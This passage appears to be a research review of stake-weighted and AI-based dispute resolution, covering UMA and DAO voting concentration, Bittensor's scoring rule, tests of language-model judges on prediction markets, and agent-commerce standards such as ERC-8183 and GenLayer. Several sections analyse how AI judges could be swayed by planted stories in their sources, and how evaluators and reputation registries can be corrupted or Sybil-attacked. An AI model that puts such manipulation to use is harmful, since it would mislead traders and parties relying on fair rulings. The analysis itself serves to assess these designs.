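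Even taken together, the Journal's findings don't establish that a few rich gamblers are judging their own bets. Having a Polymarket account doesn't mean that a voter bet on the disputed question, and a count of disputes with "at least one" interested voter doesn't distinguish someone with ten tokens from someone with a million. A better test would be to add up the voting weight of everyone with a bet on the winning side and check whether the answer would have passed without it. Researchers could use this test to check the UMA founder's claim that such votes have never changed an outcome, at least for the bets they can trace.

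Large holders' dominance also matters less in some votes than in others. In more than half of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined, voters decided only that it was too early to answer. When the owners of the ten largest wallets correctly vote that a football match hasn't finished, their power does no harm. And if these holders supply most of the votes in most disputes, they must also have supplied most of the votes for many rulings that were plainly right.

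### Turnout and concentration in DAOs

The most recent broad study of DAOs is *Systematizing DAO Governance*, by Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026). They started with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and removed tests, duplicates and any whose token they couldn't match to market data. This left 54 DAOs, which they examined as of 5 October 2026. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, and just 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

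In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 42 percent of the delegated voting power and the ten largest controlled 98 percent. The median number of delegates needed to form a majority was two, and no DAO needed more than 15.

Turnout was also low. In the median DAO, voters used 4.3 percent of all tokens in recent votes, so an attacker who bought slightly more than that from non-voters could outvote all the usual voters combined. The mean was higher, at 9.4 percent, because a few DAOs had much better turnout. Han and colleagues compare participation in DAOs to that of small investors in company votes, but company bylaws generally require a majority of the voting shares to be represented at a meeting, a much stricter quorum than DAOs tend to set.

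Even where DAOs have a quorum, it often provides little protection. Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the delegates' voting power in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of them the largest delegate could meet it alone. That delegate still needs a majority to pass a proposal, but may have one if nobody else votes. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the voting power that holders had delegated, so those DAOs can't pass anything until holders delegate more tokens.

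Larger DAOs don't seem to distribute votes much more equally. Those with more valuable tokens had more delegates and token holders, but votes were not clearly spread more evenly among them. The comparison covered only 28 DAOs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Earlier studies also found that a few voters held control. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Feichtinger and colleagues, which found that in 17 of 21 governance systems, fewer than ten participants held control. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) followed Uniswap from September 2020 to April 2022 and found that the largest voter cast 46 percent of the votes on average, though concentration gradually declined. These studies cover different DAOs and measure different things, so they can't show whether voting power in DAOs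 in general has become more or less concentrated since.

Insiders hold some of this power. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.5 percent of them, contributors such as founders, administrators and developers had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone. Insiders can also profit from a vote without changing its result. The same paper cites evidence that people who manage DAO proposals trade on what they know and beat the market by 9.5 percent, while other voters earn no significant short-term gain.

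Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, studied forum discussions from 14 DAOs and argue that delegation often makes inequality worse, though it should help in principle because busy token holders can lend their votes to somebody who reads the proposals. They partly blame the way Tally lets people sort delegates by voting power, since users tend to pick from the top of the list, which makes the largest delegates even larger. They also found that token holders often choose delegates whose voting records don't match the holders' stated priorities.

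A delegate's power is less secure than an owner's. Fabi and colleagues note that token holders can take their votes back at any time, and that a delegate automatically loses the votes of holders who sell. They found considerable turnover in large DAOs among the delegates whose votes decide outcomes. A delegate with 42 percent of the votes may therefore behave more like a politician who needs to keep supporters happy than like a majority shareholder. But withdrawing support often comes too late to stop a particular abuse because, as Han and colleagues explain, DAOs typically fix everyone's voting power, including delegated votes, when a proposal is created. Holders who discover during the vote that their delegate is supporting a theft can only punish the delegate afterwards.

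### How Bittensor scores AI models

Bittensor is a blockchain network that uses stake to judge the work of AI models. Its currency, TAO, was worth about $3.4 billion in total in March 2026. The network consists of subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Participants called miners run the models, and validators test and score the results. Of the new currency that a subnet receives, 41 percent goes to miners, 41 percent to validators and the people who stake behind them, and 18 percent to the subnet's owner.

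Validators often disagree about how good a model is. Bittensor combines their scores with a procedure called Yuma Consensus. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe the version in use until February 2025, which ran every 360 blocks:

1. Each validator gives each miner a score.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that has the support of at least half of the stake. A validator supports a score by giving that score or a higher one.
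3. The software lowers any score above this benchmark to the benchmark. It leaves lower scores alone.
4. It multiplies each validator's resulting score by that validator's share of the stake and adds up the results.
5. It divides the miners' 41 percent among them in proportion to their totals.

Suppose three validators hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of the stake and score a model 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The support for each score is:

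| Score | Validators who gave at least this score | Share of stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The one with 15% | 15% |
| 0.8 | Those with 25% and 15% | 40% |
| 0.2 | All three | 100% |

Only 0.2 has the support of at least half of the stake, so the software lowers the other two scores to 0.2. The model's total is then

0.60 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The result reflects only the largest holder's opinion. An ordinary stake-weighted average would have been 0.455, and the median of the three scores is 0.8.

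The effect on pay depends on the other models' scores. If the subnet has one other miner and all three validators score it 0.5, the disputed model gets 0.2 / 0.7, or 29 percent, of the miners' money. With the ordinary weighted average, it would get 48 percent.

The procedure lowers high scores to the level that validators holding half of the stake support. Otherwise, a validator with 15 percent of the stake could earn some money for a friend's useless model by giving it top marks. The procedure can therefore resist a dishonest minority, but it gives the majority a great deal of power.

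A majority holder can use that power to cut a competitor's score to zero, but can only partly inflate a favourite's. If the validator with 60 percent of the stake scores a bad model 0.9 and the other two score it 0.2, the benchmark is 0.9, but the two low scores still count, so the total is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62. Since miners share a fixed pool of rewards, lowering competitors' scores may be enough to increase the favourite's share.

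A small change in stake can also change the result a lot. If the three validators kept the same opinions but held 49, 31 and 20 percent of the stake, the score of 0.8 would have 51 percent support and become the benchmark. The model's total would then be about 0.51 instead of 0.2.

Validators also have a financial reason to agree with the majority. Each validator earns a share of every miner's success, based on the validator's stake and how highly it scored that miner, and the software averages this share over time. Before calculating the share, the software lowers any score above the benchmark partway toward it. In the example, the validator with 25 percent of the stake would receive 44 percent of the validators' income from the disputed model without this penalty, and 38 percent if the software lowered such scores halfway to the benchmark.

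As in UMA, there is no outside check on whether the majority was right. The penalty is the same for a validator who spots an excellent model before the large holders do as for one who praises a bad model.

### Who holds Bittensor's stake

Lui and Sun collected 6.7 million daily wallet records covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025 from all 64 Bittensor subnets active at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of the wallets could form a majority. Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they may have an interest in making Bittensor look bad, but their data come from public blockchain records, so others can check the figures.

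The 90 percent figure somewhat overstates how concentrated control was, because it covers miners as well as validators. Miners' stakes don't count in Yuma Consensus, so including miners with little stake raises the top-1% share without changing who decides the scores. Among validators alone, the median top-1% share was still very high, at 66 percent.

The percentages needed for a majority are also hard to interpret, because they include wallets that had presumably left. Some subnets in the study had over 10,000 wallets, but a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Counting the extra wallets makes the winning coalition look like a smaller fraction of the subnet. Lui and Sun also calculated the figure from daily snapshots and got around 1 to 2 percent, which is about three to five wallets in a full subnet.

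Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets. Concentration fell during a subnet's first six months and then levelled off, so a new subnet with few participants was the easiest target.

Lui and Sun also measured how closely participants' rewards correlated with their stake and with their performance. For validators, the correlation with reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 for stake and about 0.5 for performance. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) For miners, it was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and only 0.1 to 0.3 for performance. They conclude that Bittensor mostly rewards wealth, not quality.

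The validators' result is unsurprising, since the rules pay them according to their stake. The miners' result is harder to explain, because the formula for their pay doesn't include their stake. Lui and Sun think that stake drives miners' earnings, but earnings may instead drive stake, with successful miners keeping what they earn as stake.

The study's measure of performance is also weak. It rates miners by a "trust" score that comes from the validators, and validators by how closely they agree with the rest. If a majority holder unfairly gives a good model a score of 0.2, the model's trust score may fall along with its pay. The study therefore can't show whether Bittensor underpays the best AI models, which would require testing the models independently. One proposed reform would base miners' pay partly on trust scores. This would strengthen the link between the scores and pay, but could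 reward miners even more for pleasing the largest validators.

To prevent majority control, Lui and Sun propose that the software ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. When they applied this cap to the historical data, the median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. They also tried counting a root or the logarithm of each stake, which penalised large holders less but made a majority only two or three times harder to assemble.

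The simulation assumes that large holders wouldn't respond to the cap, but they could avoid it by splitting their stake among several wallets. Suppose the stakes in the earlier example are 60, 25 and 15 tokens, and the software ignores anything above 25. The largest holder then has 25 of the 65 tokens that count, and the benchmark rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the holder divides the 60 tokens equally among three wallets, all of them count again and the benchmark falls back to 0.2. Bittensor's limit on places in each subnet would make this harder, since every extra wallet needs a place. But the cap still does little unless the network can also detect who owns the wallets.

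Some of the largest stakes combine tokens from many people. TAO holders who don't run a validator can stake behind one and share its earnings, and Yuma Consensus counts their tokens as part of the validator's weight. A validator with 60 percent of the stake may own very little of it and could lose its majority if enough of these holders moved their stake. Lui and Sun didn't study how often they do. Holders may also accept unfair scoring as long as the validator keeps paying them well.

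### Bittensor since February 2025

The data end the day before an upgrade called Dynamic TAO. Until then, the network's 64 largest validators had decided how much new currency each subnet received. The upgrade made each subnet's share depend on how much people stake in it. Lui and Sun expected this change to substantially affect how power is distributed.

By March 2026 the number of active subnets had doubled to 128, and subnets had their own tokens, worth about $1.4 billion in total, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. Miners still received 41 percent of each subnet's income, validators 41 percent and owners 18 percent.

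Before the upgrade, stake was most concentrated in new and small subnets, and many more subnets are new now. The added subnets could still mean more independent groups of validators. The average subnet's token is worth about $11 million in total, so buying a dominant position in one subnet may be much cheaper than buying one in TAO.

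## Experiments on voting rules and AI judges

Researchers can't easily use records of real votes to separate the effects of a voting rule from the effects of who chose to vote under it. In an experiment, they can assign the rule, or give old disputes to a different kind of judge and compare the answers. Researchers have tried both, but in neither case could a dishonest voter win money.

### A vote on how an AI should behave

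In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 American users of generative AI how a language model should describe political videos. Participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on whether and how to change the model. They could keep it as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions. They had 48 hours to vote through Inclusive.AI, a platform the researchers had built to work like a DAO.

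The platform randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. In two groups, everyone got the same number of tokens, and in the other two, a fifth of the participants got 80 percent of the tokens. In each pair, one group used weighted voting, where each token counts as one vote, and the other used quadratic voting, where the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens give two votes.

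In a group of 30 with unequal power, six people would each have 16 times as many tokens as any of the other 24. Under weighted voting, those six have 80 percent of the votes and can pass whatever they agree on. Under quadratic voting, if everyone spends all their tokens on one option, each of the six has only four times as many votes as any of the other 24. The two groups then have the same number of votes, as long as nobody can split their tokens among several accounts.

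The table shows how the average participant divided their tokens and rated the voting process out of 5:

| | More facts | Emotions | Feedback | No change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal power | 43% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 33% | 31% | 22% | 12% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal power | 39% | 29% | 19% | 12% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 40% | 24% | 19% | 14% | 3.93 |

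The request for more facts came first in every group. Sharma and colleagues argue that the participants with most of the tokens influenced the results, because the gap between emotions and feedback was narrower in the unequal groups. Under weighted voting, the gap was about 10 percentage points when tokens were equal and 5 when they were unequal. But with 30 people or fewer in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The averages also count every participant equally, however many tokens they had, so they don't show how the richer participants affected the final tally.

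Participants were mostly satisfied in all four groups, and the highest rating came from a group with unequal power. Answers to more specific questions did show a preference for equality. Participants with equal power rated the process about 0.8 points higher for political equality, and both equal power and quadratic voting made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. One participant liked that a richer voter's tokens counted only by their square root. Some doubted that developers would act on the vote.

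Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their experiment can't support this, because no group used one person, one vote.

Nobody in the experiment had a reason to capture the vote, since everyone received $30 whatever the result. Because tokens were assigned at random, participants with many tokens wanted, on average, the same things as everyone else. Giving them more power made the result depend on fewer people, but didn't push it in any particular direction. In a real token system, people choose to become large holders, often because they want something from the votes.

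An experiment like this can show whether people understand a voting rule and consider it fair, which matters if the losers are supposed to accept the result. It can't show whether a large holder would vote for a false answer to make money. To test that, researchers could ask questions with known answers, pay some large holders a bonus if a false answer wins, and let participants buy one another's votes.

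### Old Polymarket disputes, new judges

Language models could also replace the voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that had resolved after a dispute. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

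| Model | Agreed with the final result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Disputed questions seem to be harder than ordinary ones. In an earlier test, reported in Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, GPT-4o got 89.3 percent of 1,660 high-volume Polymarket outcomes right, about 11 points above its score on the disputed markets. The two tests used different search tools, so the comparison is rough.

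The scores measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If 10 of the 259 results were false, a model that got every question right would score 96 percent, while one that copied UMA's answers would score 100. If the Ukraine minerals market was in the sample, a model earned credit for saying that Ukraine had agreed to a deal. A model could therefore score well by reproducing the captured rulings it was supposed to prevent.

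Copying was also possible in practice. The only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to ignore later information, so a search could still return an article about the ruling. The answer may also have been in some models' training data, since the argument over Zelensky's suit made news worldwide.

Many of the 259 results may not have come from a token vote. Wen and colleagues describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. In that sequence nobody challenged the second proposal, so there was no binding vote. Only about one in six of the disputes Nechepurenko counted reached a binding vote. If the sample is similar, the models mostly agreed with answers that traders had stopped contesting.

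The best model disagreed with the final result in 27 markets, which would be the most informative cases to study. Independent reviewers could read the rules and evidence without knowing either answer, then decide the correct result. If the model was right in most of these cases, its 89.58 percent agreement rate would understate its accuracy.

The models were much worse at predicting which markets people would dispute. Given equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best of four models was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that the wording of the rules has little to do with whether a dispute occurs. The models may instead have been bad at spotting ambiguous wording. But Liu and colleagues found that many challenges happen because somebody proposed an answer too early, which no model could predict from the rules alone.

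### Three models and a debate

The Yale thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models judge better than one. Its 1,189 questions came from KalshiBench, a collection of resolved markets from the American exchange Kalshi. Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve, so these answers could be wrong too, but nobody could have changed them by buying tokens.

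The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis and GPT-4o in the results. Each model received the same sources, up to ten per question, and answered yes or no with a level of confidence. Kota then combined the answers by majority vote and by confidence-weighted vote, and separately had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again.

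| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

The confidence-weighted vote beat the best single model by 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls this statistically significant but reports no test of that comparison. If the models had made independent mistakes, a majority should have been right about 91 percent of the time. But when DeepSeek got a question wrong, Llama also got it wrong 77 percent of the time.

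Kota blames the poor result after deliberation on confident models talking others out of correct answers, but this happened too rarely to explain a drop of seven points. The models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. When all three agreed before the debate, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they agreed in the independent run, so something else probably differed between the two runs. The evidence that debate does harm is therefore weak, but debate doesn't seem to have helped either. On questions where the models initially disagreed, they were right only slightly more than half the time after debating.

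When the independent models split two to one, the majority was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when they all agreed and their average confidence was high. A court could let the models settle the questions they agreed on with high confidence, nearly half of the total, and send the rest to people. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions, so the 98 percent figure might be a little lower on new ones.

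But more than half of the majority vote's mistakes, about 114 of 203, were unanimous. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level during 2025. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "No" because they found no report of the rise. The models also had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, whereas UMA's voters can answer "too early".

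Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93 percent of questions about sports, 66 percent about cryptocurrency and 58 percent about companies. Chainlink, which sells oracle services, had found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, which scored 99.7 percent on sports and about 85 percent on cryptocurrency and politics. An overall score can therefore be high because the test contained many sports questions.

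### Better models, similar mistakes

Newer models have overtaken all of these and would probably get more of the same questions right, but a panel of them might still not catch one another's mistakes. Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, and several studies in 2026 measured how far language models' errors are from independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A majority of 100 human annotators supplied the right answers. The correlation between two models' errors, written r, averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

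effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. If the correlation stays the same, adding judges cannot raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli also tried giving more accurate models more weight, but this recovered little of the lost accuracy.

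In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked more recent models to pick the better of two AI answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Five weaker models with public weights made far more mistakes, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

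Strong models are still the better choice if the only aim is to answer ordinary questions correctly. By majority vote, the three strong models scored 93.3 percent and the five weak ones 70.5 percent. Hossain and colleagues made the judgements more independent by mixing six strong models with the five weak ones, but that panel scored 91.5 percent, less than the three strong models. On a second set of questions, about the safety of AI answers, the strong models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel did best.

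Shared mistakes matter more for resistance to capture. A briber has to win over token holders one at a time or in groups, but a misleading source that fools one model may fool most of a panel with no extra effort. Running more copies of one model gives the least protection. In Wen and colleagues' test, Qwen Max repeated its answer three times in 96 percent of markets, so asking it again added very little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges for online shopping data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges, some of them the same model with a different prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

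Using models from different companies doesn't always help much. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same company. Developers of systems that rely on panels of AI validators, such as GenLayer, should therefore measure how often their models fail together instead of counting the models.

### Who controls an AI judge

In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues for AI judges. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a large investor in cryptocurrency companies. He proposes that a market's creator record the exact model, prompt and permitted sources on the blockchain before trading begins, so traders who dislike the arrangement can stay away. When the market closes, that model reads the sources and decides who gets paid.

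This would remove several weaknesses of a token vote. A model has no tokens to sell and no bet to protect, and nobody can bribe it. Nobody could change the instructions during a dispute, as Polymarket can with its clarifications. An AI judge is also cheap and avoids the days-long wait for a disputed vote. Kota puts the cost of UMA's own experimental bot at about half a cent per question.

But somebody still has to choose the model, the prompt and the sources. In the Strategy market, a prompt about when the company sold its bitcoin would have led to "Yes", while one that required confirmation by the deadline would have led to "No". Fixing the prompt in advance is an improvement because it lets traders see this choice before they bet. They would still have to notice the ambiguity, and people often don't until something unusual happens.

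The owner of an AI judge can also have their own interests. In spring 2026 Aron D'Souza launched Objection, a "private AI tribunal" for people who wanted to challenge claims in the media. One of its backers was Peter Thiel, who had paid for the lawsuit that destroyed the news site Gawker. Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, reports that the site went offline in late May. D'Souza said that customers wanted more complex investigations and that his team was rebuilding the site. Parmar doesn't show that any ruling was biased, but a journalist challenged on Objection had reason to ask who had set it up, even though the model had no stake in the outcome.

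Someone could also influence an AI judge by planting stories in the sources it relies on. Hall concedes this but thinks that using many reputable sources would make it expensive. Human voters can fall for false reports too, but they can argue about a suspicious source for a day or two before voting. In Kota's test, all three models read the same search results, so a false report in them would have reached every judge.

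Hall responds to the problem of honest mistakes by arguing that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", since traders can take its habits into account. This works for professional traders who can run the model themselves, but someone who bets on the event without testing the judge would lose money to them. The company that runs a commercial model could also change or withdraw it before a long-running market closes. A model with public weights avoids that problem, but makes it easier for anyone to study its mistakes in advance.

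Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes an oracle in which a model answers first and token holders can overturn its answer only by a large majority. Gensyn, which is developing such an oracle, calculates that the best threshold is 1 − e, where e is the probability that the model is wrong. With a 5 percent error rate, overturning an answer would take 95 percent of the vote, which makes a correct answer much harder to attack than under UMA's 65 percent rule.

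But a 95 percent threshold also makes a wrong answer much easier to defend, because anyone with slightly more than 5 percent of the vote can block a correction. UMA's five largest wallets averaged about 9 percent of the votes each in 2025, so the largest could have done this alone. Gensyn treats the overall risk as small because the model is rarely wrong, but an attacker can wait for a market where the model has made a mistake they can profit from.

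Gensyn acknowledges that language models make mistakes in patterns people can learn, and suggests checking each model against past questions before using it. If UMA's voters supplied the answers to those questions, the check would have the same flaw as Wen and colleagues' test, and a model could pass by agreeing with rulings that large holders had captured. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the outcome would have to review the old rulings first.

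## Proposals for conflicts between AI agents

Suppose one company's AI buying agent, which can find and pay suppliers, orders profiles of 10,000 businesses for $200 from another company's selling agent. The file arrives on time with 10,000 rows, but 3,000 of them have no revenue figure. The buying agent calls the data incomplete and refuses to pay. The selling agent replies that the order didn't specify revenue figures.

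Going to court is impractical for small claims between AI agents. Civil disputes in the US take 344 days on average, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Several developers have proposed ways to settle agents' disputes in minutes or hours. They disagree about who should decide the outcome, and some would leave it to voters who hold stake.

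### A single evaluator

ERC-8183 is a draft standard for hiring agents through programs on Ethereum. Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider gets the money. The data order would go like this:

1. The buying agent creates the job, names an evaluator and sets an expiry time.
2. The agents agree on the price, and the buying agent puts $200 in escrow, where the program holds it until the job ends.
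3. The selling agent submits a reference to the file.
4. The evaluator either completes the job, which pays the seller $200 minus any fees, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund.

Once the money is in escrow, the buyer can't withdraw it alone, which protects a seller who has started work. But the rules allow the buyer to be the evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could read a good file, reject it and pay nothing. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can rule however it likes, and the standard has no arbitration or appeal.

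The evaluator also has to choose between paying everything and paying nothing. The standard doesn't allow partial payment, whereas a human mediator might well give the seller $140 for 7,000 complete rows. An evaluator can decline to rule only by letting the job expire in the buyer's favour. A participant in the forum thread *ERC-8183* mentions a test job in which the evaluator had insufficient confidence and released the payment anyway. In another test from the same thread, an evaluator asked three AI models about a piece of work. Two approved it, but the third found the evidence insufficient, which left the score below the evaluator's threshold, so the client got a refund.

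The sample code published with the standard has a bias in the other direction. If the operator sets an evaluator's fee, the program pays it only when the evaluator approves the work, so the evaluator always has a financial interest in approving.

*SoK*, a survey of security problems in agent commerce, lists four ways to corrupt an evaluator. The seller can bribe it or secretly run it. An attacker can register many evaluators to improve the odds that one gets the job, or insert their own by getting a transaction processed just before the one that assigns the evaluator.

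The evaluator can be a program, so two agents who don't trust each other could name one that refers the question to a court. But anyone can trigger the refund once the expiry time passes, even if the court is still deciding, so a buyer who was losing could appeal until time ran out. The seller should therefore insist on an expiry time late enough for the longest possible appeal to finish.

The standard also leaves open how an evaluator should reach its decision. *RFC*, a proposal on an Ethereum forum, would have both agents agree beforehand on the AI model that judges the work, its prompts, the evidence it may use, and who wins if the answer is unclear. Either agent could then run the judge privately before starting a dispute, which should prevent a lot of pointless disputes. But a commenter who had used an AI judge this way reported that about 4 percent of its verdicts changed on a rerun,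 mostly in borderline cases. Those are the cases that people bring to court, and the data order looks like one of them.

Another commenter found a gap in the proposal's first version, which ignored a judge's verdict if its confidence was below 0.7 but didn't explain how to combine the confidence scores from several runs. In the commenter's example, the scores are 0.99, 0.99, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. A program that used their average, 0.81, would pay the seller, while one that used their median, 0.69, would refund the buyer. The revised proposal no longer uses confidence scores. It treats any panel that isn't unanimous as undecided, and the rule agreed in advance then determines who wins.

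### Reputations for less than a cent

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to stake. They suggest getting the reputations from another draft standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), which describes three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, one collects ratings from clients, and one lets independent validators record checks of an agent's work.

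The identity and ratings registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined them on the Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain blockchains up to 13 May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 percent on each blockchain had a valid registration file with at least one service endpoint, an address where other agents could reach them. The registry for independent checks, which would be the most useful one in a dispute over incomplete data, had not yet launched on any of the three.

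Ratings are easy to fake. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a new account and rate it from there. Reviewers don't have to show that they hired the agent, and on each blockchain at least 98.7 percent of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

A single rating can also be absurdly large. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one more rating of

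(n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this trick but not a patient cheat. A seller with 20 ratings that average 80 could reach an average of 90 by adding 20 perfect scores. On Base, where the median cost of posting a rating was 0.27 cents, that comes to about 5 cents.

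Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source, a common sign of a Sybil attack. This flagged 59 percent of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74 percent on Ethereum and 91 percent on Base. The method could overcount if unrelated reviewers got their first tokens from the same service. But without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have had no ratings, so even a large overcount would leave a serious problem.

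The standard's designers expected others to build services that rate the reviewers, so that people wouldn't rely on the raw average. Xiong and colleagues say these services don't exist yet. They would still have to deal with agents that change identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reputation only works if an agent can't come back under a new name. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so a seller with a bad record could buy an identity with a good one.

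### GenLayer and the Internet Court

GenLayer replaces the single evaluator with a panel. Its validators are computers connected to language models, and their owners stake a token called GEN. According to GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles*, owners configure the models, subject to the network's requirements. For each case, the software picks one validator at random as the leader. The leader puts the question to its model, for instance whether the file matches the order, and proposes an answer. The other validators on the panel work out their own answers, cast encrypted votes, and then reveal them. If a majority agrees, the answer becomes final unless somebody appeals in time. GenLayer justifies the method with Condorcet's theorem.

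Stake affects who gets onto a panel. A validator needs at least 42,000 GEN and has to be among the 1,000 with the most stake. Its owner can stake its own tokens or attract tokens from other holders, who delegate them for a share of the rewards. GenLayer's staking rules then set the validator's chance of selection in proportion to

√(0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × delegated stake).

Because a validator's chance of being chosen scales with the square root of its stake, one with 100 times as much stake as another is only ten times as likely to be chosen. GenLayer says this prevents "whale dominance", but it does so only if large holders keep their tokens with a single validator instead of splitting them among several.

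If 100 honest validators hold 420,000 GEN each and an attacker holds 4.2 million, the attacker has about 9 percent of the tokens but only 3 percent of the selection weight when they are all in one validator. Dividing the same tokens among 100 validators with the minimum stake raises the attacker's share of the weight to 24 percent. The attacker would have to run 100 machines, and once all 1,000 places were taken, validators with the minimum stake would be the first to lose theirs. Still, the formula rewards splitting, which makes no difference under ordinary stake weighting.

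Anyone who dislikes a ruling can post a bond and appeal. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader proposes an answer, and the old and new validators vote on it together. The panel doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A panel of five would exceed GenLayer's current limit of 1,000 validators after eight doublings, though Unchained, a crypto podcast, describes escalation to as many as 1,500.

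GenLayer's general description of appeals instead refers to a "fresh, larger validator set". The difference matters if an attacker has already won the first round. Suppose the attacker with 24 percent of the selection weight holds three of five seats and the honest validators all vote correctly. If the original five stay and five more join, the attacker needs at least three of the new seats to keep a majority, and the probability of that is about 9 percent. With ten entirely new validators, the attacker would need at least six seats, and the probability falls to 1.6 percent.

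GenLayer's slashing rules penalise validators who miss a deadline, and its staking rules also warn of penalties for supporting fraudulent transactions. Software can detect a missed deadline more easily than fraud in a disagreement about whether a company profile should include revenue, because a validator who votes for a friend looks just like one whose model interpreted the order differently.

The Internet Court, launched on 10 July 2026, is meant to connect GenLayer to the rest of agent commerce. The GenLayer Foundation leads the 27 companies behind it. Their standard combines existing tools so that an agent can find a seller through ERC-8004, hire it through ERC-8183, pay it, and bring a dispute. The Sociable, which discloses a commercial tie to one of the companies it covers, reports that GenLayer handles disputes alongside Kleros and UMA.

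Kleros and UMA would suit different versions of the data dispute. Kleros could have a few human jurors read the order and the file. UMA could rule on a claim that the seller delivered what the order required. Either would probably take days, and at Polymarket's usual bond of $750, a challenger would risk almost four times the value of the order. Using UMA would also expose agent commerce to its concentrated voting power.

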